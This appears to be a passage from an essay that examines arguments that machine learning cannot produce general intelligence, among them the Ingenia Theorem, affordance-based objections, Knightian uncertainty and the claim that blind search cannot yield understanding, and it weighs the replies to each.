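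Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe *s*. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose 4 behaviours out of 100 are human-like and the margin is 1/*n*². When *n* is 100, a program passes if it behaves in a human-like way 4.01% of the time. The learning method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

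To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of *n* binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. For strings of 100 digits, "noticeably better" could mean being right more than about 50.1% of the time. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method and most computer scientists think none exists.

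Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program existed, the method would probably find one that beat guessing. If no short program could beat guessing, none of the resulting programs would. The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and call this the Ingenia Theorem.

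They conclude from it that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. In their view, building separate models of language, perception and reasoning would not help, because an efficient way of making and combining them would solve the intractable problem. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

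### Which examples does the learner have to handle?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that the puzzle is hard but does not accept that it shows anything about human behaviour. He points out that the proof needs a learning method that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on examples of human behaviour. A method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the strings in the puzzle, and then nobody could use it to solve the puzzle.

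Some data are unlearnable in practice. If the labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, a learner will find no usable pattern. Human behaviour has a lot of structure by comparison. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of letters that break every rule of grammar.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would lead to false conclusions. The mathematics uses nothing specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images, and conclude that no network can learn to classify them, which a network did in 2012. One could even conclude that no method can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

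An older result has the same limitation. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can still train networks with billions of parameters because the proof concerns the worst possible examples. But it does show that a search isn't guaranteed to find good parameters even when they exist.

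Defenders of the theorem could argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, because a person can follow the steps of any algorithm, including an encryption method. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they usually need pen and paper for this. Learning becomes easier if the examples include what they write down. Without those notes, the task may become one that nobody needs to solve, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. He adds that a proof would have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no bias helps on every problem, but one may suit human behaviour very well.

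Children give us good reason to think that such a bias exists. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then children learn to produce human behaviour by computing from a limited number of examples. Evolution supplied their bias, and engineers may not find one as good. But that difficulty is different from the one in the theorem, where Dr. Ingenia can freely use any method.

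Language models also seem to meet the theorem's low standard. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, a model that correctly predicted the next token of human text only 1% of the time would do about 2,500 times better than chance, and trained models do far better than that. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns how the computation required grows with *n*, not how much is required at any particular *n*. For the same reason, we could not use the theorem to determine how much computation is needed to handle the situations people face.

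Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable. Some of the researchers who wrote the 2024 paper restated its conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal. They said that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

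If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out every method of learning from human examples, whether by gradient descent or random changes. It would not cover natural selection, which had no human behaviour to copy, or programs like AlphaZero that learn without human examples. But the proof rules out only a method that learns efficiently from every possible source of examples, and a search for intelligence doesn't need such a method.

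### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman raised a different objection in 2022, based on how organisms differ from algorithms. They start from affordances, the opportunities that things offer to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses, and no rule leads from the known uses to the next one.

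Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm can work only with the categories and operations it was given, so it cannot discover a use that lies outside them. They say an organism can, because it must keep itself alive and so has its own goals, which make some things useful to it. They conclude that AGI is impossible as long as AI research relies on algorithms.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the impossibility of a complete list. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, yet programs regularly prove new theorems. In the same way, a program might find many new uses for a screwdriver without being able to find them all, and people can't find them all either. To separate organisms from algorithms, one would have to identify a use that an organism can discover and no algorithm can.

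Trained systems already find uses that nobody listed for them. Networks controlling Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated cheetah made it slide along on its body instead of running, a use of its torso that the researchers had not specified. Success at ARC-AGI-3's games also depends on discovering what each control and object can be used for.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that people had defined the cheetah's possible movements and the games' controls in advance. But a person also acts through a fixed set of muscles, and can describe any invention with the 26 letters of the alphabet. A limited set of basic actions can produce far more combinations than anyone could list. K2-Horizon's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁸ different 20-token passages, and one of them could easily describe a new use for a screwdriver.

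Their point about goals is harder to answer. Engineers chose the cheetah's reward, whereas nobody assigns a hungry animal the goal of eating. Whether this matters depends on what we mean by intelligence. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman count choosing goals as part of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require it, so a system could score well on that measure without being generally intelligent in Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's sense.

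A more general reply is that organisms are physical systems and, according to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a powerful enough computer could simulate any finite physical system. A sufficiently detailed simulation of an animal would then find whatever uses the animal would find. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject this reply as part of their case that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are entitled to question the principle, since it is not a proven theorem. But if it were false, we would lose one argument for machine intelligence, and machine intelligence might still be possible.

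If Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right, no search that ends in a computer program can produce intelligence, whether it uses gradients, random changes or a method nobody has thought of. Their argument does not rule out search itself, because natural selection produced the organisms they contrast with programs. They think evolution needs organisms' own agency to keep producing truly new forms, so they would not credit blind selection alone. But the first self-maintaining cells cannot have depended on the agency of earlier organisms.

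### A future unlike the past

Joel Lehman, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues argued in January 2025 that machine learning has a blind spot for futures that nobody can describe in advance. They borrowed the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in a bet on dice, and uncertainty, where they are not. A company planning for the next 50 years faces uncertainty, because some of what will happen is not on anyone's list of possibilities.

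They focus on reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Calculating an expected value requires a probability for everything that might follow each action, and the standard theory treats those probabilities as fixed. The sum therefore leaves out any event that isn't in the model. Lehman and colleagues, for example, would not trust a self-driving car trained only in the United States to drive on British roads, although American tourists manage to drive there.

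Evolution has no such formula, yet it has produced species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered. Lehman and colleagues attribute this partly to diversity. Evolution keeps many lineages that live in different ways, and unforeseen events eliminate some of them. Suppose a new disease has a 90% chance of killing any one lineage. If there are 100 lineages and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all share the same weakness, the chance that all of them die is 90%. Developers who release millions of identical copies of one trained model face the same risk of shared weakness.

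Diversity also helps a search succeed. If Lenski had started one flask instead of twelve, he would probably never have seen bacteria evolve to use citrate.

However, the comparison is too favourable to evolution, because we see the lineages that survived and easily forget the much larger number that died out. In the disease example, about 90 of the 100 lineages would disappear. This is acceptable if all that matters is that something survives, but a car maker cannot let 90% of its designs fail on public roads. The survivors are also robust only to surprises like those their ancestors met. Many island birds lost the ability to fly and had no defence when people arrived with rats and cats.

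American tourists also cope with British roads without relying on diversity. Each of them adjusts within a few minutes, using a brain that can learn. A trained model may be able to adjust similarly in context, and the improvement on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that this ability is growing. Those games test it only partly, because people designed them to be solvable, and a real surprise may not be.

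Lehman and colleagues have identified a limit of present training rather than of search. Their example of success, evolution, is a search without foresight, and they discuss how engineers might build its mechanisms into algorithms. Gradient descent is compatible with this approach, since developers could use it to train a varied population of models in environments that keep changing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a step in this direction, although the system tests all its agents on a fixed set of tasks.

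Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar point but reach a much stronger conclusion, that nobody will ever be able to build models that behave intelligently in open-ended, non-ergodic environments. In an ergodic process, one long record is enough to learn the odds. Rolling one die for long enough, for instance, shows how any similar die will behave. The history of life is not ergodic. Watching eleven of Lenski's flasks for 80,000 generations, for example, would not have shown what happened in the twelfth.

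No amount of past data can guarantee correct predictions in an open-ended environment, but intelligent behaviour doesn't require them. A farmer who cannot forecast next year's harvest can still store grain in case it is bad. Natural selection built human brains using only past events, and they cope reasonably well with such environments. A lack of information about the future therefore does not rule out machine intelligence.

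Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a brain is a complex system, not a model of one. Their argument then depends mainly on the claim that computers cannot do what brains do, rather than on claims about the environment. They also dismiss rising test scores because some answers had leaked into training data, some tests were badly constructed, and developers optimise for the test. These problems are real, and SWE-bench is an example, but leaked answers are a poor explanation for success at hidden games. If their argument is correct, it rules out every search for a computer model of intelligence, but it does not rule out natural selection producing intelligence in people.

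### Understanding from a process that has none

Many people object more simply that a process that understands nothing cannot produce something that understands. Gradient descent only adjusts numbers to reduce an error, so on this view its products can imitate understanding but never have it.

The usual reply is that this objection would also rule out human minds. Natural selection understands nothing, but it produced people, who understand many things. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that a process without understanding can produce it.

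In *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, Masley (2026) discusses why many people who accept evolution still resist the idea that blind search can produce intelligence. He thinks they treat evolution as an interesting fact about distant ancestors rather than as an explanation of every part of how they think. If evolution was unguided, then a blind process built the human mind out of physical parts, one small step at a time, and nothing outside that process added any information. He observes that people who say they believe this often still talk as if "real" understanding or creativity could not come from physical processes.

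One objection is that understanding depends on something non-physical that people have and machines lack. Masley replies that natural selection could use such an ingredient only if the ingredient affected bodies enough to change how well they reproduce, and if genes encoded how to use it. But it would also have to affect matter so little that no physics experiment has ever detected it. A non-physical mind that moved even one neuron would break the conservation of energy or momentum.

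His reply works only against people who accept that evolution was unguided. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, for example, argues that if our minds came from a purely natural, unguided process, we would have no good reason to trust them. Selection rewards behaviour that helps an animal survive, whether or not its beliefs are true. One answer is that false beliefs about predators, food and distances usually lead to worse behaviour, so selection would favour fairly reliable beliefs about them. This answer gives less support to our beliefs about subjects that didn't affect survival, but people can check many of those beliefs by experiment.

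The objector's best answer is to accept that a blind process produced human understanding but point out that it also produced living bodies, which minds developed to keep alive. *The Frankenstein Fallacy in AI*, an opinion piece in the advertising trade publication AdNews, argues that minds evolved because organisms had to deal with danger, scarcity and other members of their species, and mistakes could kill them or keep them from having offspring, whereas a language model has no hunger to satisfy and no life to lose. On this view, human minds show that blind search can produce understanding in a living thing, but not that it can do so in a program.

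This answer identifies a real limit on the parallel, but it also replaces the original objection, that the process lacks understanding, with a new one, that its product lacks a body and has nothing at stake. The new objection needs its own evidence, and the reason something evolved does not settle what else can do the same job. Kidneys evolved because animals that could not clean their blood died, but a dialysis machine also cleans blood, with nothing at stake.

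Whether understanding is like cleaning blood, a job that a machine can do without being alive, depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding arithmetic means being able to solve new problems, explain the steps and notice mistakes, then a machine could do that without being alive too. If it also requires that things matter to the one who understands, then a body, or something that plays the same part, may be necessary, and test scores cannot settle whether anything matters to a system.

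The original objection excludes all search, and human beings are a counterexample. The revised objection excludes only searches whose products have nothing at stake, probably including those that produce current language models. It would allow gradient descent if the result were a robot that had to keep itself running. It might even allow some programs, since Avida's organisms also reproduce and die. Anyone who says simulated deaths don't count would have to explain what a physical body adds.
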